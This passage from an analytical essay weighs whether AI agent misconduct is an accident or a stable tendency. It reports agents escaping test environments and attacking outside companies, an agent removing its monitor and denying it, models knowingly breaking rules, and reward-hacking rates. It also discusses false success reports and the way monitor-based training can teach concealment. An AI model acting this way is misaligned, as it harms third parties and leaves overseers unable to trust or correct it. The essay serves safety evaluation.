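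OpenAI had judged an incident in July more harshly. Its agents left their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". It blamed misalignment patterns including reward hacking and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Persistence was therefore treated as a sign of misalignment in July but as possibly benign in October. The two incidents differed greatly in harm, but the amount of harm does not establish the cause.

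Anthropic also retreated from an earlier classification. It had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The letter appears in a critic's list of complaints that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Misconfiguration and misaligned goals could both have contributed. A wrong setting may give an agent access to outside systems, but something in the model or its instructions must still lead it to attack them. Running other models in the same faulty set-up would show how much the model contributed.

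Anthropic also uses a class between a slip and a hidden aim. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists no dangerous "coherent misaligned goals" but some limited "context-dependent misalignment". NDTV reported that Anthropic attributed the limited misalignment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to the model trying to complete its objective by any means, which better prompting could correct. Others can test this prediction by rewording prompts.

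### Cheating rates and outside reviews

Outside testers mostly class misconduct by what the agent did and leave the reason open. The security company Gray Swan runs a public tracker that counts reward hacking across 25 scenarios, and iAfrica reported the results in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

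Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so they must come mainly from the models and how their developers trained them. The averages do not show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in about one run in 125 in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A developer would treat the first pattern as random variation and look for a specific cause of the second.

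The definition of cheating also affects the count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action that goes outside a test's permitted scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. It uses a language model to read the transcripts and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the model may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST has a narrower class, "solution contamination", for agents that solve a task with information they would not have in the real situation. People check each case NIST reports.

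Some transcripts give evidence of what an agent knew. The Decoder, a news site, reported that in AISI's tests GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These cases fit "knowingly" better than "mistake", because an agent that has just written down a rule knows it. The written reasons may still have had little influence on the action, as the experiments that removed sentences from models' reasoning showed.

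A clean result on one test is weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct. The newsletter Transformer was sceptical when OpenAI publicised a cheating score of 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra on a test that largely recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. In October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its monitor and denied doing so.

The most detailed outside judgement concerns Anthropic. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the company's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October it published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim is right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because training had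 given them good aims or safeguards would stop them.

METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. A low risk rating on these grounds does not establish whether the models' rare misconduct is accidental or reflects a stable tendency, and it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

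### What a wrong class costs

If developers dismiss a stable tendency as a glitch, the tendency stays in the model. Suppose the agent falsely reports success on 3% of its failed tasks, always and only when the result is hard to check. Running the task again, the usual remedy for a glitch, would produce the same false report. Over a million failed tasks, the agent would misreport 30,000. Other agents might also copy the behaviour, as Vaid found with cheats in a shared record.

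Retrying can even make a true glitch worse. If the 3% rate is the same on every task and the user tries up to ten times, stopping at the first reported success, an impossible task will appear finished 26% of the time. A vote among ten attempts would almost always give the right answer.

The opposite error is to suspect a hidden aim when the agent only needed to see the whole log. Researchers could then spend months on probes and extra monitoring, and might also train the model against the reports that their monitor catches. Shah and colleagues warn that training on a monitor's verdicts could lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. If the agent had no aim to hide, this training would at best leave the logs cut off as before.

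Which error is worse depends on what the agent can do. Let q be the probability that the behaviour is a stable tendency, L the loss from ignoring a real one, and I the cost of a needless investigation. Investigating is worthwhile when

q × L > (1 − q) × I

For an agent with access to security systems, the loss might be 100 times the cost of investigating, so a probability of about 1% is enough to justify an investigation. For an agent on a hobby project, the loss might be only a quarter more than the cost, so the probability would have to exceed 80%.

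Some safeguards can help before anyone knows the cause. Shah and colleagues recommend automatic checks on an AI system's actions as a remedy for mistakes. In this example, a separate program could run the tests and send the result directly to the user. That would catch the false report whether it came from a cut-off log, an unlucky token or a learned habit of claiming success. It would miss the drift case if the program ran the same outdated tests as the agent.
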